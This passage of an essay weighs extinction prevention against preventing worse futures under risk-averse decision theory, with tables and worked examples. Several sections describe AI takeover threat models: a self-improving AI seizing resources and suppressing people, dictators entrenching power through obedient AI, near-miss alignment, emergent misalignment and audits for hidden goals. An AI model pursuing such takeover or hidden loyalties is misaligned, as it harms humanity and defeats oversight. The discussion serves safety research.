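Even if futures vary continuously, extinction might be the only event with lasting effects, because dictatorships and changes in values might fade over the centuries. But MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. An advanced AI that enforces a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups and check new versions against old ones, which no human institution can do. Star systems may also be easy to defend, so whoever settles them first could keep them. Earlier events matter because they determine who is in charge when lock-in becomes possible. A dictator might use ten years in power to gain another twenty, and reach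 advanced AI within that time.

They conclude that longtermists should work on "grand challenges", decisions that could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Their examples include rights for digital minds, the rules for dividing up space and the distribution of power over AI.

Their argument is weakest as a guide to what to do instead. They define Maxipok strictly, so that, for example, any action with 90% of the greatest possible impact must have about 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Maxipok can fail that test and still be the best rule of thumb available. A milder form of Dichotomy might be enough to support using it that way. If most lock-ins that would make the future worse would also destroy at least nine tenths of its value, they count as existential catastrophes, which Maxipok already covers.

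How space is divided could also favour Maxipok. If thousands of groups shared it, their successes and failures would average out and no one could do much to change the total, so the main task would be to survive until then. MacAskill and Assadi's argument works best when a few large groups divide space.

Locking in better values is also politically difficult. Rival governments can agree not to end the world without agreeing on what a good world looks like, and a campaign for better values is likely to look like a bid for power. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, raised a more basic worry, that nobody knows whether slowing or continuing AI development would lower existential risk. Attempts to improve lock-in face the same uncertainty, so it does not favour either side.

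MacAskill and Assadi want better futures of every kind, but a risk-averse person may disagree with them about which improvements are worth pursuing. At the 1% risk of extinction in their example, only someone with k above about 5 would choose the world government. Suppose instead that the risk is 3%, the government would still remove it, and an ordinary future has a value of 1.

| Choice | Expected value | REU, r(p) = p² |
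|---|---|---|
| No world government, 3% risk of extinction | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| World government, future 5% worse | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| World government, with a 1% chance of a tyranny worth −1 | 0.931 | 0.911 |

A risk-neutral person would refuse the government, but a moderately risk-averse one would accept it, because they would take a slightly worse future to avoid extinction. If the government created even a 1% chance of a tyranny as bad as an ordinary future is good, the risk-averse person would refuse it too.

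## Work that serves both goals, and work that serves only one

The world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example removes a risk of extinction and may create a risk of tyranny, so anyone considering it must decide which risk matters more. Many people who work on catastrophic risks think such choices are rare. They argue that the forces most likely to wipe out humanity are also most likely to leave it in a terrible future, so most useful work makes both outcomes less likely. If they are right, a donor can fund that work without deciding whether to be risk-averse.

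### Causes that the two risks share

An AI takeover could kill everyone, or it could produce a civilisation that creates huge numbers of suffering minds. A war between great powers could end in extinction through nuclear or engineered biological weapons. It could also lead armies to rush autonomous weapons into use before anyone knows who really controls them, and 80,000 Hours describes such weapons as one route to a military coup. Political polarisation makes it harder to agree on safeguards, and it gives people who fear their opponents will seize power a reason to seize it first.

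Reckless AI development has similar effects. According to *Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, a report by the research organisation Forethought, developers in a race find it harder to invest in safety and to slow down between human-level and superintelligent AI, when safety work is especially valuable. Guarding against AI takeover, coups and the spread of dangerous technology takes time and money, so racing makes all three more likely.

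Some funders already support work that serves both goals. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* describes a 2025 programme of grants to defuse competition between the United States, Russia and China, partly by strengthening diplomatic channels. A donor worried about extinction and one worried about permanent tyranny could both support it.

In Pettigrew's model, with k = 1.5, a project that cuts extinction risk by 1% is worth funding if it also cuts the risk of a long miserable future by at least 0.006%. This is because a 1% cut in extinction risk leaves the donor 89 million units worse off, while a 1% cut in the risk of misery is worth 15 billion units. Most work that makes war or reckless AI development less likely would probably meet this threshold, so even a donor who accepts Pettigrew's whole argument has reason to support it.

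But shared causes also make some ways of preventing extinction look worse. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe this century if it is well run and 38% if it is badly run. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world they saved is badly run. The future they saved is then worth 1.9% of the best feasible future, compared with an average of 10%.

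The same reasoning applies to misery. Suppose the catastrophe is extinction, and that survival leads to a long, miserable future 0.1% of the time in a well-run world and 1% of the time in a badly run one. The table compares two projects that reduce the probability of extinction by the same amount.

| Project | Extinction risk | Risk of long misery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.359% |
| Cut extinction risk by the same proportion in both kinds of world | 19.64% | 0.362% |
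| Make a badly run world one percentage point less likely | 19.64% | 0.354% |

Bunkers might cut extinction risk without changing how well the world is run, and in this example they make misery about 1% more likely. Better relations between great powers might make a badly run world less likely, which makes misery about 1.5% less likely. The overlap argument therefore supports work on the shared causes, but not every project that prevents extinction.

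### Why AI safety is the main example

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) describe how an AI takeover might happen. Developers build an AI with roughly human abilities, and it designs better and better versions of itself until it is far more capable than people. Whatever its goals, it can pursue them better with more resources and fewer threats to its survival. So it has a reason to take over the world and kill or permanently suppress people, and it would probably succeed.

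In entrenchment, a human ruler uses superintelligent AI to dominate the world and then hands power to it. The AI's goals might come from direct programming, a study of how the ruler spoke and behaved, or a digital copy of the ruler's brain.

Unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, either outcome could leave a very large civilisation behind. Greaves and MacAskill point out that more resources help with many different goals, such as building grand temples, doing research or making paperclips. The ruling AI would therefore have reason to settle other star systems and create a large workforce. The workers might nearly all be AIs, but if they were conscious, it would matter how well their lives went. A dictator might also want many human followers.

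AI safety work can therefore affect both whether humanity survives and how good the future is, which makes it hard to say which of the two goals it serves. In March 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether the next donor should reduce the chance of "our" extinction or increase the value of futures in which "we" survive. The organisers defined "we" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth. From this definition, one participant in the *Discussion Thread* concluded that work on AI risk is almost entirely about the value of the future, because AI could survive even if every human died. Another thought the definition was so far from the ordinary meaning of extinction that they ignored it.

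An organiser then suggested that takeover by an unconscious AI should count as extinction, while a world with morally valuable digital minds should not. The first participant objected that this made the definition depend on a moral judgement about which minds matter. But a risk-averse person has to make that judgement, because a takeover that leaves only unconscious machines is about as bad as extinction, one that creates flourishing minds may be much better, and one that creates suffering minds may be far worse.

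Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the value of AI safety work does not separate extinction from worse outcomes. They assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and they estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports these numbers, although the median AI researcher in a survey of 352 put the existential risk at 5%. The table compares this estimate with two of their others, using their main figure of 10²⁴ future beings.

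| Work | Spending | Fall in risk over the century | Future lives gained per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | $1.2 billion | About 3 in a trillion | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | $250 billion | About 1 in 2.2 million | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 trillion |

By these estimates, work on AI does about 5,000 times as much good per dollar as the pandemic spending and over three million times as much as the asteroid search. The pandemic figure is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes broad spending on health care instead of measures aimed at the worst outbreaks. Even so, a longtermist who trusts the estimates will spend mostly on AI, where the two goals overlap most. But the AI estimate does not show how much of the benefit comes from preventing outcomes worse than extinction.

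### Six kinds of work compared

The overlap varies a great deal from one kind of work to another.

| Work | Risk it mainly lowers | Could it raise the other risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid defence | Extinction | Only because survivors might face a bad future |
| Pandemic preparedness | Extinction | Stockpiles barely, but surveillance and strict control of biotechnology could help a tyrant |
| Technical alignment | Both | Yes, if AI obeys a dictator or learns human values almost correctly |
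| Limits on the concentration of power | Worst futures | Yes, if more groups gain dangerous technology or race to develop it |
| Preventing conflict between AI systems | Both | Possibly, because a badly designed measure could backfire |
| Protecting digital minds | Worst futures | Possibly, if misaligned AI gains money and legal rights, though fair treatment could also make takeover less likely |

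Asteroid defence is the clearest case of work that serves only one goal, preventing extinction. Much pandemic preparedness is similar. Forethought mentions stockpiles of protective equipment, bunkers and a type of ultraviolet lighting that could sterilise the air. A single company, foundation or country could provide any of these without anyone else's agreement, and none of them gives a ruler much extra control over people.

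Conflict between AI systems could cause extinction if it became a war, and it could cause suffering if one system threatened to harm conscious minds to get its way. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* names safe Pareto improvements as a promising remedy. These are changes to how parties bargain that leave each of them at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. For example, two AI systems that might fight over territory could agree to simulate the war and accept the result. The organisation has started drafting policies on safe Pareto improvements for AI companies and also studies when promoting such agreements might undermine them.

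Protecting digital minds might also reduce the risk of extinction. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill suggests giving AI systems decent welfare standards and an income, and paying them if they reveal that they are misaligned. An AI with something to lose would have less reason to rebel, especially if it were averse to risk.

Suppose an AI has an even chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it values money in proportion to the amount, it will refuse any settlement below $500 trillion. A risk-averse AI might accept a tiny fraction of that, so MacAskill wants developers to try to make AI risk-averse about resources. Two serious obstacles are that an AI cannot enforce a contract in court and cannot easily tell whether an offer is real or a test.

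### Alignment that succeeds for a dictator

A dictator can use AI to entrench their power only if it is aligned to obey them. As 80,000 Hours points out, people who want to seize power may hesitate to use AI if they fear that it will turn on them. Research that makes AI reliably obedient removes much of the risk of AI takeover, but it also removes that fear. Even without a dictator, a civilisation whose AI systems all served particular people or groups could still drift towards outcomes that nobody wants, as the computer scientist David Duvenaud argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

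Whether this makes alignment research dangerous depends partly on whether human rule would be worse than rule by a misaligned AI. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking it would. Developers can reward AI for kindness and monitor it closely, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty. Someone willing to take over the world is also likely to be worse than the average person, and might be sadistic or vengeful, unlike an AI with strange goals.

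Davidson also gives reasons to doubt this. If an AI seizes power, its training has failed badly, and people know much less about the range of values an AI might have than about the range of human values. A dictator with secure power would have less to gain from cruelty. It has also become harder to defend the idea that malice is mainly a human problem, since the Center on Long-Term Risk helped to discover emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it malicious in general.

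In the discussion of Forethought's post on AI-enabled coups, one reader argued for tolerating a human takeover. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value but rule out an AI takeover, which would destroy nearly all of it. By expected value, the human takeover is an improvement whenever the chance of AI takeover is above 10%. With the risk function r(p) = p², the threshold falls to about 5%, because a risk-averse person will give up more to avoid the larger loss.

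This calculation treats human rule as reliably tolerable. If human rule instead has a 2% chance of producing a hell ten times as bad as an ordinary future is good, the threshold rises to about 32%. It is almost the same with or without risk aversion, because r(p) = p² gives extra weight to both disasters. In this case, the probabilities of the two disasters matter much more than the donor's attitude to risk.

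It is also doubtful that a human takeover would prevent an AI takeover. Most people would oppose a coup, so its leader would have to rely on AI, and a misaligned AI could take power for itself instead. If the AI did hand power to the leader, that would suggest that alignment had gone well and that an AI takeover had been unlikely anyway. The prospect of ruling the world would also give developers more reason to race.

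Alignment research need not aim to make AI obey whoever is in charge. 80,000 Hours suggests training AI to follow the law and checking that documents that set out how AI should behave rule out helping with power grabs. Audits for hidden goals serve both purposes because they could reveal an AI's own plans or its secret loyalty to a person. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* (2026), by a member of EuroSafeAI, proposes requiring several people to approve important actions and giving AI models different allegiances so that they check one another. A risk-averse researcher has a strong reason to prefer this kind of alignment to simple obedience.

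### AI that is almost aligned

An AI with a goal unrelated to human concerns, such as making paperclips, would create suffering minds only if they were useful to it. An AI that has learned human values with a small error could be worse. It might fill the universe with conscious beings but misunderstand what makes their lives good, or a mistake might reverse the sign of its goal, so that it maximises what people most want to avoid. Writers on s-risks call this a near miss.

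As alignment research improves, fewer attempts to build AI should fail, but a larger share of the failures may be near misses. Suppose research cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 9%. If one takeover in a thousand would lead to astronomical suffering, the chance of that outcome falls from 0.01% to 0.009%. But if near misses raise that share to one in 900, the chance returns to 0.01%. Someone trying only to prevent extinction would count a near miss like any other failure, but a risk-averse person may consider it worse than all the other failures combined.

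Successful alignment also gives a hostile AI something to threaten, because a threat to torture simulated people works only on an AI that cares about them. This makes it more important to develop safe ways for AIs to bargain, alongside work on alignment.

This does not mean people should stop working on alignment. If they did, AI companies would still try to align their systems, probably with less care, so nobody knows whether an extra alignment researcher makes astronomical suffering more or less likely. The effect of research aimed directly at the worst failures is easier to predict. For example, researchers could try to design AI so that no small mistake could turn its goals into something worse than extinction.

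The Center on Long-Term Risk studies the personas, or characters, that models develop in training, and considers malicious personas an especially worrying failure for s-risks. Its researchers led work on inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, so that the model is less likely to behave that way when nobody asks. Anthropic found that the method prevents the broader misalignment that can follow when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks. The Center has also tested whether training on zero-sum games makes a model spiteful. This research can make a takeover less harmful even if it does not make one less likely.

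### Global controls that make tyranny easier

Some measures against extinction work by putting dangerous technology in fewer hands. If only one group could develop advanced AI, competition would not push it to cut corners on safety, and if only one group could make biological weapons, terrorists could not make them. MacAskill told Wiblin that many people who worry about existential risk favour quite intense concentration of power for this reason, at least until the danger has passed. He favours spreading power out because rulers with total power tend to have terrible characters and nobody to challenge their ideas, though he does not think the opposing view is insane.

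Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines a milder form of centralisation, in which Western countries would merge their efforts to build human-level AI. It tentatively concludes that this would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though the question is very uncertain. It is also unclear whether a single project would slow the race with China. The report therefore favours work that would help whether there were one project or several.

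Private companies can concentrate power too. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, but argues that restricting access for safety is leading to a world in which a handful of companies decide who can work on the most advanced systems. Konwinski proposes a well-funded research commons, not openness regardless of the risks.

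Government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so, according to 80,000 Hours. Publicising the danger could also give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or lead rivals to do it before someone else does. For these reasons, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind but not to work on it directly yet.

Controls on AI can avoid creating a single ruler. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing AI capabilities widely when that is safe and otherwise giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. MacAskill proposes that a coalition of democracies build superintelligence together, since one democracy might become authoritarian but a whole coalition is unlikely to. It would also be less likely to build an AI loyal to a single head of state.

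A coalition would probably act more slowly than a single authority, so it might reduce extinction risk by less, but that may be worth accepting for a risk-averse donor. With Pettigrew's figures, a risk-neutral donor should support a control that cuts extinction risk by 1% if it raises the risk of long misery by less than about 1%. For a donor with risk aversion of k = 1.2, the limit is about 0.09%, and at k = 1.5 no increase is acceptable.

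### People, money and the chance of success

Far more people work on controlling AI in general than on preventing the worst futures. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and its older profile, *S-risks*, estimates that fewer than 50 work explicitly on s-risks. The member of EuroSafeAI counts perhaps a dozen people working full-time on extreme concentration of power. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants on that problem, worth $4 million, although more private funding was available.

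The Center on Long-Term Risk is one of the few organisations that focus on s-risks. It is small, and it lost its executive director in January 2025 and its research director that August. For 2026 it sought $400,000, partly to hire one to three empirical researchers, a researcher to study when interventions would be safe, and a community coordinator. That is about 1/3,000 of the cost Greaves and MacAskill give for finding the remaining large asteroids.

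If returns diminished in the same way in every field, a new researcher would make about 20 times as much proportional progress in a field of 50 people as in a field of 1,000. But headcounts exaggerate how neglected work on preventing the worst futures is, because many alignment researchers reduce the risk of those futures without aiming to. The more the two goals overlap, the weaker the case for specialised work based on neglect.

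80,000 Hours thinks only some AI safety work bears directly on s-risks, mainly work on how AI systems interact and on preventing design mistakes from having extremely bad results. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* explains that many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks involve AI companies, government safety institutes and the wider AI safety community. A specialist in s-risks may therefore achieve the most by working with people mainly concerned with AI takeover.

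Forethought guesses that improving the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times as neglected as ensuring survival, and expects the gap to last. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, so Americans as a group should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all by 0.1 percentage points. They now spend far less than that, but spending should grow as the dangers become clearer. Hardly anyone has a similar personal stake in how people use distant galaxies or treat digital minds.

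Forethought's estimate covers all work to improve the future, most of which has little to do with futures worse than extinction. The same essay says that if the case for such work fails, the reason is probably that the work is not tractable enough. Rules on AI rights or the settlement of space need governments to cooperate, and some would go against the interests of people alive now. Some of the problems will arise only after AI can do much of the thinking, so early research may be irrelevant. Several participants in the *Discussion Thread* gave tractability as their reason for prioritizing extinction prevention. One of them was also uneasy about shaping the future beyond making sure that it exists, since the ideals of a century ago now look bad.

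Forethought replies that problems usually differ in tractability by a factor of 100 or less, which is smaller than their differences in scale or neglectedness. But the difference in neglectedness that Forethought estimates is also about a factor of 100, so a difference in tractability could cancel it out. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still developing ways to tell whether its own proposals would help or do harm.

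### How risk aversion changes the choice

Serving both goals can make a project worth funding without making it the best one. Suppose four AI projects cost the same and change the two risks by the amounts in this table. The percentages are invented for illustration, and the values, in billions of units, are based on Pettigrew's figures.

| Project | Extinction risk | Risk of long misery | k = 1 | k = 1.2 | k = 1.5 |
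|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General alignment research | −1% | −0.5% | +15.0 | +7.1 | +7.4 |
| Audits for hidden goals and loyalties | −0.5% | −0.75% | +12.5 | +9.6 | +11.2 |
| Safeguards against seizures of power | 0 | −1% | +10.0 | +12.0 | +15.0 |
| Central control of AI development | −1% | +0.25% | +7.5 | −1.9 | −3.8 |

General alignment research is worth funding at every level of risk aversion, but it is the best of the four projects only for the risk-neutral donor. Even at k = 1.2, safeguards against seizures of power are the best choice and central control becomes harmful. At k = 1.5, preventing extinction has no value of its own, so the donor should choose whichever project does most to prevent misery.

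With other assumptions about the future, the order hardly depends on risk aversion. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of extinction, a 1% chance of misery and a modest future worth half as much as a flourishing one, general alignment research comes first, central control second and the safeguards last, both by expected value and with r(p) = p². A risk-averse person who expects ordinary survival to be clearly good should therefore keep working to prevent AI takeover, but should choose methods that don't help a dictator when they work about as well as the alternatives.

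Risk aversion is therefore rarely a reason for AI safety researchers to leave the field. It can be a reason to spend more time on whom AI systems obey, whether they could become malicious, and how they bargain. It also gives funders a reason to pay for audits and research on personas, and to be wary of plans that put AI under one authority. How far to move in that direction depends on how likely a survivable but terrible future is, and on whether donors should be risk-averse on behalf of future people.

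## Whether to be averse to risk on behalf of future people

A donor who chooses between preventing extinction and preventing worse futures is choosing for people nobody can consult. Most of them will live long after the donor has died, and whether many of them ever live depends on how the future goes. Under risk-weighted expected utility (REU), people who agree about how good and how likely each outcome is can still reasonably choose differently, because their attitudes to risk differ. The donor therefore has to decide whose attitude to use.

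### Buchak's default

Buchak holds that when we choose for another person, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". By "risk-avoidant" she means giving extra weight to worse outcomes. Mogensen retells her example of an acquaintance whose injury is either a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat cures a spasm completely but causes intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice leaves moderate pain in a spasm and mild pain in a pulled muscle. It seems right to apply ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

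She compares risk with ice cream to explain why caution should be the default. If most people prefer chocolate, that is a good reason to buy chocolate for an acquaintance, even though many prefer vanilla. But if a sizable minority would refuse a risk, we are not entitled to impose it just because most people would accept it.

Because we don't know how future people will feel about risk, Buchak concludes that decisions whose largest effects fall on a large group of them should be very risk-avoidant. She applies this to climate policy, assuming that governments are responsible for their present citizens and people living over the next 200 years or so.

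At her rough limit of reasonable risk aversion, the worse half of the possible outcomes counts five times as much as the better half, so r(½) = 1/6 and k is about 2.6. In Pettigrew's model, preventing extinction becomes harmful at a much lower k of about 1.41, where the worse half counts only 1.7 times as much. The table shows how the two extreme futures in his model contribute to the value of the whole prospect.

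| k | Weight of worse half relative to better half | Long happy future | Long miserable future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +10¹⁴ | −10¹² |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | +3.2 × 10¹¹ | −1.5 × 10¹² |
| 2 | 3 | +10⁹ | −2 × 10¹² |
| 2.585 (Buchak's limit) | 5 | +1.2 × 10⁶ | −2.6 × 10¹² |

At the limit, a one-in-100,000 chance of a billion wonderful years for ten billion people is worth about as much as 15,000 wonderful lives of 80 years. A donor who accepts the default for future people and these probabilities should give the happy future almost no weight. But the default can still favor preventing extinction, as it does at a k of 2.6 if the happy future has a probability of 10% and the miserable one 0.1%.

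### The hikers and the revised principle

Pettigrew agrees that cautious people deserve extra weight. In his example, eight hikers have roped themselves together on a snowy mountain. The leader reaches a dangerous stretch where one fall would injure everyone, and has to decide whether to go on without time to ask the others. All eight agree on how good the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, but three are more risk-averse and would turn back, while the other five would go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

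But he finds Buchak's default too strict. Her principle forbids taking a risk for an acquaintance if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that they would refuse it. Yet a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens would refuse the danger. There is also no special reason for caution when nobody can be harmed. If a holiday in Budapest would certainly be very good and one in Bucharest would be either good or wonderful, booking Bucharest does not wrong a risk-averse companion.

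His revised principle covers choices that might harm the people they affect:

1. If we are unsure of one person's attitude, we should combine the attitudes they might have, according to how likely each is, but with extra weight on the more risk-averse ones.
2. If we choose for a group, we should combine its members' attitudes, again with extra weight on the more risk-averse ones.
3. If we don't know the group's attitudes, or which people the choice will affect, we should do this for each possible population and then combine the results in the same way.

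Since studies suggest that most people are risk-averse, Pettigrew thinks the third part may well require even a risk-neutral donor to prefer extinction.

The answer depends on how we combine people's attitudes to risk. As an illustration, he suggests taking a weighted average of everyone's risk functions. If some people are risk-neutral and everyone else has k = 2, then with his own figures, preventing extinction becomes an improvement once the risk-neutral people have about 2% of the total weight. Their share alone gives the long happy future a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁷, two thousand times what the others would give it. If the first group were instead mildly averse to risk, with k = 1.2, they would need about 14% of the weight. But if we averaged the values of k, his conclusion would stand, because 2% of risk-neutral people would only lower k from 2 to 1.98. His argument that everyone should prefer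 extinction therefore needs a reason to use one method rather than the other, and he leaves the method open.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that the hiking example supports any such principle. They think the leader should turn back because going on would expose the others to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky procedure on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how that patient feels about risk in general. And nobody thinks it is wrong to give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew avoids condemning the gift only by restricting his principle to choices that might do harm.

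They also ask why another person's attitude to risk should bind us. If that attitude is only a personal judgement about how to pursue one's goals, we have little reason to adopt it unless we are that person's legal proxy or elected representative. The governments in Buchak's climate example arguably are representatives, but a private donor is not.

### Going against everyone's wishes

Using other people's attitudes to risk can lead to a choice that all of them oppose. In Pettigrew's example, Ann is risk-neutral and Bob has k = 1.4. Someone must choose for them between two options whose results depend on a fair coin.

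| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 12, Bob 0 (total 12) | Ann −8, Bob 0 (total −8) |
| Option B | Ann 1, Bob 12 (total 13) | Ann 1, Bob −8 (total −7) |

Ann prefers A, which is worth 2 to her, while B is worth 1. Bob also prefers A, because the gamble in B is worth −0.42 to him. But B gives a higher total however the coin lands, so anyone who cares only about total welfare should choose B. Pettigrew replies that the conflict isn't specific to REU, since someone who maximises expected total welfare would also choose B. He attributes it to the difference between Ann's and Bob's attitudes.

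The philosopher Jacob Nebel pointed out, in a comment on an online version of the argument, that this is not quite right. People who share the same attitude to risk can all prefer an option that is certain to have a worse result, unless that attitude is neutral. In a case from Mogensen, Afryea and Beom-seok both have r(p) = p². They can each keep 5 units of welfare, or toss a coin that gives 11 to one of them and 0 to the other. The toss is worth 2.75 to each, so both would rather keep their 5, even though the toss guarantees a total of 11 instead of 10.

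There are therefore two ways to be risk-averse on behalf of a group. We can add up what each person's prospects are worth to them, which gives 10 for keeping the 5 units and 5.5 for the toss. Or we can apply the risk function to total welfare, which gives 10 for keeping the units and 11 for the toss. Mogensen argues that only the first method respects people's attitudes, because it favours the option they would both choose. Pettigrew's argument about extinction uses the second method.

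In reply, Pettigrew said that we owe people a justification for the risk function we use, not for the choice itself, since the probabilities and values come from evidence and morality. Mogensen answers with a case in which two options always produce the same total welfare but distribute it differently, and Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer the same one. Someone who picked the other could say that it maximises risk-weighted total welfare under the risk function Afryea and Beom-seok share. But both options do that under any risk function, so the justification doesn't depend on their attitudes. Mogensen adds that a strict consequentialist has no reason to privilege anyone's attitude to risk, since respect for persons is not part of that theory.

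### People who may never exist

Adding up individual prospects fails when the choice affects who will exist. A person who exists in only some outcomes, like nearly everyone in the far future, has no level of welfare in the others. Mogensen argues that such a person's risk-weighted prospect is therefore undefined, as is any sum that includes it.

One solution is to count only the people who are certain to exist. Mogensen finds this reasonable, but it makes respect for attitudes to risk almost irrelevant to the long-run future. Another is to assign a welfare of zero to people who never exist, which he thinks makes no more sense than assigning a temperature to logic.

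Treating non-existence as zero also has an extreme consequence under REU. The chance that any particular possible person will live is tiny, and the risk function discounts tiny chances of something good. If that chance is one in a trillion and k = 1.5, each happy life counts for about a millionth of its expected value, while each miserable life counts for one and a half times its expected value. Even a future with a million happy people for every equally miserable one would then count as bad.

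A third proposal is to take each possible population, add up its members' prospects on the assumption that it exists, and then apply REU to the totals. Mogensen gives a counterexample in which three outcomes are equally likely and everyone's risk function is r(p) = p².

| Outcome | Gamble G | Gamble H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Afryea 4, Csaba 0 | The same |
| 2 | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 0, Csaba 0 | The same |
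| 3 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 10 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 10, Csaba 1 |

H differs from G only by adding a life worth living for Csaba in the third outcome, but H scores 4.56 and G scores 6.67. In G, every outcome has a different population, so the totals are simply 4, 10 and 10. In H, the second and third outcomes have the same population, so the method first calculates what the uncertainty between them is worth to each person. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 2.5. Csaba's prospects are worth 0.25, so the total for that population is only 5.25.

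Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise a different difficulty, that our choices can shape how future people feel about risk. In one of their cases, a person can have a child in their turbulent twenties or wait and have a different child in their stable thirties. The first child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up risk-averse. The second would certainly have a satisfied life, but would grow up to love risk. The risk-averse child's attitude favours waiting and the risk-loving child's attitude favours not waiting, so whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude implies that the parent chose wrongly.

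A natural fix is to judge each option only by the attitudes people would have if we chose it. The second case is about where to raise a child whose life will turn out either very happy or very unhappy. A quiet suburb would make the child's life slightly better either way, but would also make the child risk-averse, while a hectic city would make the child love risk. Judged by the resulting attitudes, the gamble looks better in the city, so under this rule the parent should choose the city, even though the child's life would be slightly worse there either way.

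Pettigrew's partial answer is that taking a risk is wrong if it would be wrong for every population that might exist, even when we don't know which one will. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that it is unlikely that every possible population would be risk-averse, and that the puzzles return if populations are risk-averse to different degrees. Differences in degree are less of a problem in the extinction case than in the parent's. With Pettigrew's figures, k = 1.6 and k = 2.2 give the same verdict, so it does not matter which value future people have.

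### Many gambles taken together

Even a planner who should be risk-averse might have reason to take more risks when thinking about the long term. Stefánsson considers a policy that is equally likely to lower a population's welfare by 1 unit or raise it by 2. With r(p) = p², the policy is worth −0.25, so the planner rejects it. Two independent policies like this are worth −0.125 together, but three are worth +0.094, so the planner should accept all three. For a hundred, the expected gain is 50 units and the chance of an overall loss is 0.04%. A planner who considers all the risks of the coming decades together will therefore accept some that look too dangerous on their own.

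Stefánsson's argument has two conditions. The three policies must not succeed or fail together, because the bundle would then be worth −0.75 and the planner should reject it. The planner must also stick to the plan, because someone who expects to reject the last policy can reason backwards to rejecting them all.

Finally, society must be able to stop a policy that goes wrong. In the 1990s, Sweden opened state-funded schooling to private companies. Stefánsson reports that most experts now consider the experiment harmful, but the companies that profit from it have lobbied successfully to keep it.

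The fate of civilisation does not meet these conditions. It is a single gamble, and if it ends in extinction or permanent tyranny, no later gamble can make up for the loss. Stefánsson says that his arguments do not apply to potentially catastrophic gambles. He adds that a longtermist who expects a favourable future should be more averse to extinction than someone with a shorter view, because extinction would end a long series of good bets.

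Independence could return if humanity spread out. Suppose that humanity, if it survives this century, divides into separate civilisations with independent fates, each with the size and odds of the one in Pettigrew's model. Preventing extinction then becomes an improvement when there are about eight civilisations at k = 1.5, or about 900 at k = 2.

But their fates would probably not be independent. Civilisations that started from one planet would share values, institutions and technology, and a tyranny able to last a billion years could probably conquer its neighbours. If all of them shared one fate, their number would not affect REU comparisons, because it would multiply every value by the same factor.

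### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

A person who cares about the total value in the world is uncertain about most of it, whatever they choose. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, calls this background uncertainty and argues that it leaves much less room for risk aversion than people assume. Without background uncertainty, a cautious person can refuse a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death, because doing nothing is more likely to avoid a loss.

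Other events will also save or cost an uncertain number of lives, so whether the overall total reaches a given level depends on both the gamble and this background. If the gamble succeeds, it raises the total to at least that level when the background falls short by no more than two lives. If it fails, it drops the total below that level when the background exceeds the level by less than one life. Success therefore changes whether the total reaches the level over a range of backgrounds twice as wide as failure does. If the background is spread out widely enough, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching every level, so it stochastically dominates doing nothing. REU respects stochastic dominance, so even a very risk-averse person who follows it must take the gamble.

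In Tarsney's example, modest background uncertainty is enough for stochastic dominance to nearly match expected value. He assumes 95% confidence that the background value lies within 500 lives of its average, keeps the 50% chance of causing a death, and varies the chance of saving two lives. Expected value favours the gamble when that chance is above 25%, and the gamble stochastically dominates when it is above about 25.2%. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz independently reached a similar result in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018).

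The effect is weaker for tiny chances of enormous gains, so Tarsney's view does not require people to accept every such gamble. With the same background, a gamble whose chance of success is below about 0.3% cannot dominate saving one life for certain, however large the possible gain. This threshold falls as the background becomes more uncertain.

The background affects the choice about extinction only if it is uncertain on the scale of civilisation's whole future. The table shows how much uncertainty is needed in Pettigrew's model if the background follows the same type of distribution as in Tarsney's example. The long happy future in Pettigrew's model contains 10¹⁹ years of wonderful life.

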